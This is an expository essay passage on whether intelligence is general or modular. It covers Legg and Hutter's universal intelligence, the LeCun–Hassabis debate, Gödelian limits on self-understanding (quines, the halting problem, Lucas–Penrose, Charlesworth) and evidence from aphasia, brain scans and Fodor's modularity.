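This answers the theorem, but not yet the view that intelligence is domain-specific. Faces and grammar might have such different patterns that a learner with the right bias for one would be hopeless at the other.

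Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions that suit photographs, such as that nearby pixels belong together. The researchers turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special connection, so the assumptions were no use. The networks still predicted well, and a general preference for simple rules accounted for almost all of their success.

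Language models have the same preference. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early LLM, number sequences produced by formulas of different lengths. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Language models with random weights, which had not yet seen any text, also favoured repetitive sequences, so some of the preference must come from the design of the network rather than from human writing.

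A sceptic could say that the generality belongs to the engineers, who look at each problem and pick a suitable network. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a computer could make that choice. Suppose it tried 100 million different models and kept the one that did best on 20,000 held-back examples. The winner's accuracy on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the held-back ones, so its score is unlikely to be mostly luck. The whole procedure, including the choice of model, is then a single learner that works in many domains.

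This is good evidence that a bias towards simplicity carries over from one domain to another. But the evidence is about ways of learning, and a general way of learning can produce narrow results. A network trained on airline delays cannot classify photographs, for example. Similarly, a brain could use one learning method throughout and still end up with a separate module for each thing it learned.

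### Universal intelligence

If simple patterns are likelier than complicated ones, then a measure of general ability can give more weight to simple situations. Legg and Hutter do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They begin with a definition in words, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in *E*

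The terms are as follows:

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent is anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ.
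- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1024, and a 30-bit one has a weight of about one in a billion. Getting half the available reward in the 10-bit environment therefore adds roughly 500,000 times as much to the total as getting the full reward in the 30-bit one.

The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data, but 10 is the correct answer on the test because its rule is simpler.

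Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure, because it can only play chess, and chess is complicated enough to be given little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure how a person would score. They call the human brain "quite specialised", since much of it processes information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as a person.

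Some critics have argued that the No Free Lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem applies only when all environments are weighted equally, and their formula weights them unequally. They allow that some other theorem might limit how well a computable agent can score, but they knew of none.

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every computable environment that might explain its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. It still bears on whether abilities must be domain-specific, because it uses the same rule for everything and has no special parts for faces or grammar. An agent with unlimited computing power would not need such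 parts, so if real minds need them, it must be because their time, memory or data is limited.

But universal intelligence measures only performance, so a high score wouldn't show how a real machine was organised, or that it was built like AIXI. Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore the agent's internal workings, and say that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. By the same standard, a huge collection of separate modules would count too.

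The choice of weights is also open to dispute. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a language with a one-word command for chess, Deep Blue would score much higher. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the language is simple, but they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to choose it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The success of simple rules on real datasets suggests that the razor is sensible, but it doesn't prove that any particular set of weights is right.

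### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues go further than Legg and Hutter and argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. One of their arguments is that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Computers beat him easily, and writing a program that can do so is no longer very hard. According to The Decoder, LeCun said on a podcast that people are weak at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the branching sequences of possible moves. But this argument is about people's level of skill, while the dispute is about the breadth of their intelligence.

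Their argument from evolution has a similar limit. Improving an organism for one way of life often makes it worse at others, so natural selection tends to favour specialists. An organism suited to many environments never has the ideal combination of traits for any of them. This is a good reason to expect a generalist to do worse than a specialist in the specialist's own environment, but it doesn't show that generalists can't exist.

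Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a brain can represent only an infinitesimal share of all possible functions. They are certainly right. A function is any rule that assigns an output to each input, such as a label to each kind of mushroom. With three yes/no features there are eight kinds of mushroom and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. With 60 features there are about 10¹⁸ kinds, and the number of ways to label them is 2 to the power of about 10¹⁸. Suppose a brain could store 10¹⁵ bits, which is several for each synapse. Even if every state of the brain stood for a different labelling, the brain could represent at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ of them, a share too small to write out as a decimal.

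But the calculation gives the same result for any computer that could ever exist. Nearly all the labellings that the brain misses are also patternless, so nobody could learn one except by memorising it entry by entry. A person who can't do this lacks little that anyone would call a skill. The argument shows that people aren't universal learners, which Hassabis doesn't dispute.

In his reply, reported by The Decoder, Hassabis concedes that because of No Free Lunch, any practical, finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it is learning from. But he takes generality to be about what a system's architecture could learn given enough time, memory and data, and says a general one could in theory learn anything computable. He thinks human brains and large AI models both qualify because they are "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with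 unlimited memory that can run any program.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing general intelligence, in this sense, with universal intelligence, and say that people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On this view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

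They are right that the Turing machine comparison proves little. An old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. With enough time and memory it could run any program, but it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns. The comparison is also doubtful for current AI. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the network design behind most LLMs, do a fixed amount of computation for each input. Even when transformers write out their reasoning step by step, they fall short of a Turing machine because they can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

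Hassabis has a better argument, based on what people have done. He says it is amazing that humans invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If aircraft design falls outside that range, Goldfeder and colleagues are wrong about the limit. They could reply that it falls inside, because engineers combine skills that evolution did favour, such as planning and spatial reasoning. But then the range includes most of modern science and technology, and calling humans "specialised" is a very weak claim.

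So the two sides mostly disagree about what should count as "general". LeCun's arguments count against a mind that could do anything computable, but not against one that is general in the ordinary sense of being roughly as broad as a human's. Blind spots don't settle the separate question of whether the mind has different parts for different domains, because a mind with a single mechanism could have them too.

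### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming for AGI and aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose to measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. (They leave open what makes a task useful.)

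By ordinary standards, a system like this would be more general than any human being. Goldfeder and colleagues expect some readers to object that this is only a dispute about a word, and reply that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe that humans are general may settle for imitating humans. The disagreement is also about engineering, because Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to give the best results. They argue that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry, and that people can combine specialists into larger systems where necessary.

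Their argument for this is that a system with a finite amount of energy can spend it on a limited set of tasks or spread it over infinitely many, in which case the share for each task shrinks to nothing. This isn't decisive, because tasks overlap and don't all have to be learned separately. Someone who learns algebra, for example, has already done part of the work of learning physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but add that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same weights, an effect called negative transfer. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger for a given set of tasks, and No Free Lunch doesn't predict the result.

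The theorem also doesn't establish how much better a specialist would be. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a discussion on LessWrong, grants that for any general program of a given size, someone could probably use the same resources to write a better program for one task. But the improvement might be tiny. If it is large, engineers can use more resources and combine all the specialists in one big system.

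Goldfeder and colleagues would call that system specialised. They predict that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry won't match a dedicated protein-structure system unless it develops specialised parts inside. Some large language models are already designed this way, sending each input to a subset of their weights. This shows that dividing up the work can be efficient, but not that the divisions must follow domains like faces and grammar, since a network might divide its work in ways that no person would think of.

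*General Intelligence and No Free Lunch Theorems*, a post on LessWrong, tries to draw conclusions about the structure of minds from the No Free Lunch theorem. If reality were very regular, one simple method could handle all of it, and the theorem would hardly matter in practice. The less regular reality is, the more a general intelligence should look like a group of narrow problem-solvers. The post describes human intelligence as such a group and infers that reality is probably not regular enough for a single method.

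The conditional part of this argument is reasonable, but the inference from humans is weak. Brains could be divided into parts for reasons unrelated to how regular the world is, such as the limits on size and energy that Kokotajlo describes. Goldfeder and colleagues draw a similarly weak inference when they call the brain a "system of systems" and conclude that no single system will adapt as people do. Both arguments also depend on the assumption that the human mind is divided in this way, which mathematics can't establish.

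### An archipelago of experts

The philosopher Daniel Kilov accepts that human ability is mostly narrow but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the word "general". In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), he replies to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse-square law in physics, a single idea that applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. By contrast, they don't count a vast assembly of calculators, each good at one thing, as intelligent, however much it can do.

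Kilov objects that most people would fail this test. Even experts rely mainly on a huge stock of patterns from their own field, and their skill often fails to carry over to a neighbouring one. One reason to expect this is that as a task gets more demanding, fewer responses are good enough, so the skills needed for it become more specialised. A pocketknife will open most things, for example, while a corkscrew is better for wine but useless for almost anything else. Kilov argues that if we still call human experts intelligent, we should say the same of a machine made of millions of specialised modules. Kilov calls such a machine an archipelago of experts, because it has areas of great ability with only weak connections between them.

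This is a fairly persuasive argument about what could count as general intelligence, but it only shows that separate modules might be enough. Kilov doesn't claim that they are necessary, and accepts that some experts carry ideas from one domain to another, as physicists did with the inverse-square law.

The archipelago also has trouble with unfamiliar tasks. General intelligence includes the ability to learn them, but a fixed set of islands has no expert for a task that belongs to none of them. Many ordinary jobs also need several islands at once. Advising a company on a chemical patent written in Japanese takes chemistry, law and Japanese, and someone has to combine them. Each human expert was once a beginner who could have trained for a different career. To match people in this respect, the archipelago would need a way to make new islands, and whatever made them would have to work in many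 domains.

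## Mathematical arguments about whether a mind can understand itself

A popular version of Hayek's claim that a mind can't fully explain itself is about complexity. A commenter on *The first AI probably won’t be very smart* writes that "understanding a system is inherently more complex than that system's thought patterns". On this view, a mind that understood itself would have to contain something more complex than the whole mind. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because a more intelligent mind would have more in it to understand. If the argument is right, neither people nor human-equivalent AIs could understand themselves.

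### Programs that print themselves

The argument seems to rule out even a program that contains its own complete text. The text would have to include a copy of the text, which would include another copy, and so on forever. But programmers write programs that print their own complete text for fun, and call them quines. The trick also works in English:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

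Anyone who follows this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. It needs no endless series of copies, because the quoted words do two jobs. Written plainly, they reproduce the command, and written in quotation marks, they reproduce the quotation. In the programming language Python, a quine can take one line:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template with a gap, marked %r. The last command fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and turns the doubled %% into a single %. It then prints the result, which is the whole line, character for character.

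A quine only prints its own text, but in 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any calculation a program can do on the code of other programs, there is a program that does that calculation on its own code. Such a program could count its own characters, look for its own mistakes, or run a copy of itself one step at a time. So a system can contain a complete description of itself and use it.

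The complexity argument is right that part of a computer can't record the full state of the whole computer. A quine describes its program, not everything in the computer's memory at a given moment. A computer with *N* bits of memory can be in 2ᴺ different states, but a part of it with *N* − 1 bits can be in only half as many, so that part can't have a separate record for every state of the whole. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect part of a brain to hold a complete record of what the whole brain is doing. But understanding something rarely requires a complete record of its state, just as a mechanic can understand an engine without knowing where every molecule in it is.

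### A machine that contradicts its own prediction

Having a complete description of a system doesn't guarantee that one can predict it. Suppose someone builds a program called Oracle. Given the code of any program that answers yes or no, Oracle is supposed to predict the answer within a minute. A rival can then write a program called Contrary, which does the following:

1. It obtains its own code by the quine trick.
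2. It runs Oracle on that code, to get a prediction of its own answer.
3. It gives the opposite answer.

Suppose a program called Oracle predicts whether other programs will answer yes or no. A second program, Contrary, checks what Oracle predicts it will answer and then gives the opposite answer, so Oracle's prediction is wrong. Improving Oracle doesn't help, because someone could write a new Contrary for the improved version. A machine also can't predict its own answer correctly if it always gives the opposite of what it predicts. The same limit applies to people. If you have resolved to press whichever of two buttons you predict you won't press, you can't correctly predict which one you will press.

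An outsider can easily predict what Contrary will answer by running a copy of it for a little over a minute. The difficulty arises only when the prediction affects the thing predicted. Even then, people who predict that they will order coffee usually do, and most self-predictions can be right because most systems aren't contrary.

The best-known result of this kind is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. The problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Any program that tries will be wrong about a version of Contrary that runs forever if it is predicted to stop, and stops if it is predicted to run forever.

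### Four kinds of self-knowledge

"Understanding itself" can mean at least four things:

- **Holding a complete description of oneself.** A quine does this without understanding anything. The LessWrong post mentions that people can buy their own DNA sequence for a few thousand dollars, but one of the replies is that biologists find DNA almost completely unreadable.
- **Predicting oneself exactly.** No system can do this in every case, as Contrary shows.
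- **Explaining oneself at a useful level of summary.** This means knowing what the main parts do and how they produce the behaviour, without following every step. Another commenter on the post suggests that someone could understand every essential part of an intelligent program after years of study, and take the rest "by contract". A programmer who uses a list-sorting routine, for example, relies on what it does and needn't know how it does it.
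- **Knowing oneself by introspection.** People can notice that they are annoyed without knowing how their brains produce annoyance. How well people or AI systems introspect is a question for experiments.

People who say that a machine couldn't understand itself usually mean that it couldn't give a useful explanation of how it works. Neither Contrary nor the halting problem rules out such an explanation. Complexity could still make one hard to find, or mean that any explanation short enough to grasp would leave out too much, but that depends on the system.

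### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

People who think there is a deeper limit often cite the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems about formal systems. A formal system has a fixed set of axioms and rules, precise enough for a computer to check every proof. The standard one for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In his second incompleteness theorem, Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

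To let arithmetic describe itself, Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number. The statement "no proof in this system ends in 0 = 1" then becomes a claim about numbers. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Using the code numbers, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system".
2. If the system proved G, it could check that proof and so also prove that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G. A consistent system can't prove both. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof, which makes G true.
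3. The system can carry out step 2 itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G".
4. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would have a proof of G, and step 2 rules that out.

A stronger formal system can sometimes prove what a weaker one can't. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes a series of systems in which each proves the consistency of the one before, though none proves its own.

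An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because it can prove anything. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, derives "4 is prime" from the contradictory statements "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime". If 91 is prime, then either 91 or 4 is prime. But 91 is not prime, so 4 is. So even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little assurance that the system is consistent.

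The theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. It does not limit how well the system can describe its own workings, and the proof depends on the system being able to state its own axioms and rules in full.

### Lucas and Penrose

*Minds, machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. Lucas argues that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic works like a formal system. If it is consistent, it can't produce its own Gödel sentence, G, but people can see that G is true. Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new G. Roger Penrose defended similar arguments in books published in 1989 and 1994.

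The usual reply is that people can see that G is true only if they know that the machine is consistent. Otherwise, they can see only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas's article appeared.

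Consistency can be very hard to recognise. Koellner considers Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

If the machine were equivalent to a human mind, people would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people drop when they notice them. But engineers could also build a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them. Its statements wouldn't simply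 be the theorems of a consistent system, so Lucas's argument wouldn't apply to it. Turing had already said in 1947 that a machine "cannot also be intelligent" if it is expected to be infallible.

Penrose tried to avoid the problem by counting only the conclusions that mathematicians regard as unassailable. His 1994 argument begins by supposing that a formal system F captures my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and it remains sound if I add the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true, but the system can't prove it. Since the system is supposed to capture my reasoning, the supposition must be false. Chalmers objects that claiming to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, Penrose's contradiction doesn't refute the supposition that I am F.

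People also have blind spots like the one Lucas found in machines. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert this sentence without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. The Lucas–Penrose argument also requires that people can reason coherently about their own mathematical attitudes, which Schwarz doubts.

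Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, also holds that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind isn't a machine. Koellner supports this with results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, who studied an idealised mind that knows every logical truth and never makes a mistake. Even this mind could be a machine and know that it is one, but it couldn't know which machine it is.

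This limit on self-knowledge depends on the mind also knowing that everything it knows is true. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) proves that a truthful machine can know exactly which program it is if it gives up that certainty about itself. People already live without such certainty, so giving it up seems a minor loss.

### Gödel's either/or

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both. If some machine produces exactly the mathematics that people can prove, and all of it is correct, then by Gödel's theorem there is a truth that the machine can't prove, so people can't prove it either. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he didn't think he could prove it.

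Gödel said in the lecture that if the mind is equivalent to a machine, that machine is "unable to completely understand its own functioning". He meant only that people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the machine produces is correct, which is a narrower claim than the similar-sounding everyday one that a mind cannot understand itself. In a later conversation that Koellner quotes, Gödel said that people would lack either the machine's exact specification or the knowledge that it works correctly. They could therefore have a complete specification of their own mathematical reasoning and still be unable to prove it free of error.

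The either/or claim is also about an idealised mind. Koellner shows that it follows from precise assumptions about such a mind, but he is sceptical of the terms of the whole debate. Avron (2020) lists several other logicians and philosophers who have criticised it.

### Charlesworth's theorem

Gödel's argument needs a reasoner who never contradicts himself. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, reaches a similar either/or without this assumption. An agent, in Charlesworth's sense, is anything that receives questions and may answer them. It can be careless, inconsistent or silent. Only its first answer to each question counts, and it gets no outside help. At least one of the following is then true:

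1. No computer program can accurately reproduce the agent's answers.
2. There is a specific program such that, if someone asks the agent whether it halts or doesn't halt, the agent can't give the correct answer.

If some program reproduces the agent's answers, anyone who has that program can construct a question that the agent will fail to answer correctly. The question is whether a variant of Contrary halts. The variant uses the program to find out what the agent would say about the variant, then runs forever if the agent would say that it halts, and halts if the agent would say that it runs forever. If the agent would never answer, the variant waits forever, so the agent never gives the correct answer, which is that the variant runs forever.

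The agent has to choose between "it halts" and "it doesn't halt", because otherwise it could avoid missing any truth by calling every statement true. This makes the limit narrow, since an agent that misses the question might still say "true" if someone showed it the correct statement on its own, or answer correctly if someone described the same program with a different code number.

Charlesworth concludes that human cognition could never fully comprehend itself. The argument relies on computer scientist Donald Knuth's standard that people don't really understand something until they can teach it to a computer. If no program can reproduce people's answers, nobody can meet Knuth's standard for understanding human cognition. If a program can, people can't master some truth about a variant of that program.

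The word "fully" greatly weakens this conclusion. The theorem rules out a perfect record on questions about programs built from one's own simulation, but it leaves open having the simulation, knowing what each part does, or using it to explain nearly everything one does. Charlesworth notes that the second alternative is also true of a rock that never answers anything. So failing to answer the question correctly isn't a sign of being too complex to understand.

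The other alternative might be true if human answers depended on genuine randomness that no program could imitate. But someone who knew how likely each answer was, and why, would still understand people very well.

### Machines, people and groups

These results give little support to the everyday claim that a machine "could not understand itself". They show that a mind can't foresee everything it will do and that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, but a mind with these limits might still be able to explain how it works and find which of its parts caused a mistake.

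These arguments don't single out machines either. There is certainly a question of Charlesworth's kind that an ordinary AI program will fail to answer correctly, because a computer can reproduce the program's answers by running it, and an engineer could write that question down. The same is true of people if a computer can reproduce their answers, which it can if emulating a brain is possible. So the limit is more certain to apply to machines, but it is no more serious for them than it would be for people.

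The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested a more practical obstacle. The program that a human mind follows might be so complicated that people could never understand it well enough to construct its G. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. That reply doesn't make his argument against machines work, but it is a good reason not to assume that people working together have the same limits as one mind.

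Suppose Anna can't answer the question built from a simulation of her. Ben can run the simulation, see what she would say, and give the opposite answer. There is still a different question that Anna and Ben can't answer as a team, because Charlesworth's theorem covers any finite group of people, along with their computers. But that question is about a program built from a simulation of the whole team, so failing to answer it doesn't stop them from understanding either brain.

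A group has a similar advantage in checking its members' reliability. Alexander describes a series of machines that all know one another's exact code, and each also knows that the machines ranked below it are truthful. This works as long as the ranking doesn't descend forever. No machine in the series knows that it is itself truthful, but a machine ranked above it can know this.

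## Evidence from brain injury, brain scans and development

Brain injuries sometimes destroy one ability and leave others almost untouched, so they can help us find out whether the human mind is made up of specialised parts, which mathematics can't show.

### Double dissociation

If a stroke patient can name pictures but has trouble repeating words, different parts of the brain may do these two jobs. Alternatively, a single mechanism may do both, and mild damage to it could affect only repetition because that is the harder task. A second patient with the reverse problem would count against this second explanation, because repeating words can't be both harder and easier than naming pictures. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

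Two abilities can be impaired to very different degrees in some people and still have a good deal in common. *Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* describes a group of 30 patients, one of whom named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words correctly, while another named 28% of pictures and repeated every word. Yet across the whole group, people who did well on one task tended to do well on the other. The correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

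A double dissociation shows that damage can affect two abilities separately, but it doesn't show that each has its own module. For example, some patients lose their knowledge of living things but keep their knowledge of objects such as tools, and others show the reverse. Separate modules for animals and tools could explain this. *Hopfield neural network model for explaining double dissociation in semantic memory impairment* (Asakawa and Kyoya, 2013) describes another possible explanation, from Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues, which is that the brain may store what things look like separately from what they are for. Animals have more of their important features in the visual store, and tools have more in the other, so damage to the visual store would mostly affect knowledge of animals, even though no part of the brain was devoted to them.

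*Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can arise even in artificial neural networks that have no separable components in a strong sense. Suppose two abilities use all the same units, but one relies more on the left half of the network and the other on the right half. Damage to either half will mainly harm the ability that relies more on it.

### Arithmetic and reasoning without language

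Grammar and arithmetic are good abilities to compare, because order matters in both. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words, just as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers. Some researchers have suggested that arithmetic relies on the brain's mechanisms for grammar. If so, people who lose their grammar should also lose their arithmetic.

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested this on three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men had to choose which of two pictures matched a sentence like the ones about the lion, and to solve written problems in which the order or grouping of the numbers mattered.

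| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (guessing scores 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Written sentences (guessing scores 50) | 42/100 | 43/100 | 49/100 |
| Subtraction, in both orders | 40/40 | 35/40 | 37/40 |
| Division, in both orders | 37/40 | 34/40 | 38/40 |
| Sums with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

None of the men could build a new sentence, but all could apply a rule repeatedly to numbers. S.O., a former university professor, produced ever larger numbers below 3 by writing 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on. Baldo and Dronkers (2006) mention patients who lost their arithmetic but kept most of their language, so language and arithmetic show a double dissociation.

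Varley and colleagues point out that the results could mean either that grammar and arithmetic have separate mechanisms or that they share one, which the damage cut off from words but not from numbers. Either way, these men didn't need to put a sum into words to solve it. Language may still have helped them to learn arithmetic as children.

Evidence from recent studies of dementia is more mixed. The October 2026 review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* covers twelve studies of a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. Many patients kept much of their ability with numbers, but individuals varied widely. In May 2026, *Beyond language* reported that people with logopenic aphasia, another disease that destroys language, had severe trouble with calculation. Logopenic aphasia often affects number-processing areas in the parietal lobe, towards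 the top and back of the brain, so these patients may have lost two separate abilities at once.

Other kinds of reasoning can also survive the loss of language. In an example from The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia see that 123 has become 321 and work out that 456 should become 654. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reports that some people with severe aphasia can still plan, reason about causes, follow formal logic and work out what another person believes. Conversely, some people with brain damage have full command of language but struggle to reason.

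Some evidence suggests that reasoning does depend on language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that people with aphasia did poorly on a wordless puzzle test, especially on items that required working out how shapes were related. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some results like this, because the brain's language areas lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, and a stroke can damage both. The patients who still reason well are more informative, because there shouldn't be any if reasoning required language.

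Watumull's *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* argues that language creates thoughts rather than merely expressing them. The aphasia cases are strong evidence that adults don't need words and grammar to reason. They are weaker evidence about whether children need language to develop reasoning, although Fedorenko and colleagues note that deaf children who grow up with almost no language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, with delays in some areas.

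### Regions for language and faces

Functional MRI (fMRI) scans track brain activity through changes in blood flow and oxygen. To find someone's language areas, researchers can compare scans taken while the person reads sentences with scans taken while they read lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences form a network, mostly in the left hemisphere. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this network is active for speech, writing and sign language, and both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. It shows little activity when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or read computer code. Some of these areas already respond selectively to language by age four.

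The brain also seems to have special machinery for recognising faces. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have trouble recognising faces but can be otherwise cognitively normal. A patch on the underside of the brain called the fusiform face area responds strongly to faces. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), the same area also responds to cars and birds. It may be specialised for telling very similar things apart, and may respond strongly to faces because those are what most people have to tell apart most often. So a strong response to faces on a scan doesn't prove that the area is specialised for them.

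### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of modules in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He listed nine features of a module:

1. It deals with one domain, such as faces or grammar.
2. It works automatically. English speakers can't choose to hear English as mere noise.
3. The rest of the mind receives its results but has little access to the steps that led to them.
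4. It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
5. It is "informationally encapsulated", which means that it can't use what the person knows elsewhere in the mind.
6. Its outputs are simple. It might classify something as a dog, but not as a proton.
7. It has its own fixed circuitry in the brain.
8. It breaks down in characteristic ways.
9. It develops on a typical schedule. Children usually say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24 months.

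A module needs most of these features, and encapsulation matters most. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads on the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the viewer's knowledge doesn't reach the mechanism that judges length.

The third feature, opacity to oneself, does not follow from specialisation, because a part of the mind could deal only with faces and still be open to introspection.

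Fodor thought that perception and language were modular. Critics reply that even these systems use outside knowledge. If a cough hides the first sound of a word in "The _eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but they hear "peel" if the last word is "orange". The meaning of the sentence seems to affect what people hear, which could not happen if these systems were strictly encapsulated, or closed to outside knowledge.

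Fodor denied that general reasoning is modular, because anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe. A detective investigating a stolen painting may need facts about train times, varnish or a suspect's marriage. People also judge a new idea by how well it fits with everything else they believe. An encapsulated system couldn't do this, because it has no access to most of what the person knows.

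This is a strong argument that general reasoning isn't encapsulated, but it doesn't show that reasoning depends on a single mechanism. Several specialised mechanisms could produce general reasoning together if they shared information freely.

Fodor was also pessimistic about explaining general reasoning. He thought the specialised parts of the mind were easier to explain, because scientists can study a module by itself but can't isolate a process that might draw on anything the person knows. The more widely a process can draw on that knowledge, Fodor wrote, "the less anybody understands it".

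### Massive modularity

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in 1992 that the whole mind is modular, including the parts that reason. Philosophers call this view massive modularity. Cosmides and Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. Our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. Cosmides and Tooby held that specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection would have favoured a mind full of them.

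The main objection to this argument is that specialised knowledge doesn't need specialised machinery. One cook with a shelf of recipe books can make as many dishes as a team of cooks who each know one recipe. Similarly, a few general mechanisms with a library of specialised programs might have served our ancestors just as well. The argument also has little bearing on problems our ancestors never faced, such as algebra.

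Another argument for massive modularity is that nobody has time to consult everything they know, so each mental process must be cut off from most of it. But a process can have access to everything and use only a little, just as someone with a library card can borrow any book without reading them all.

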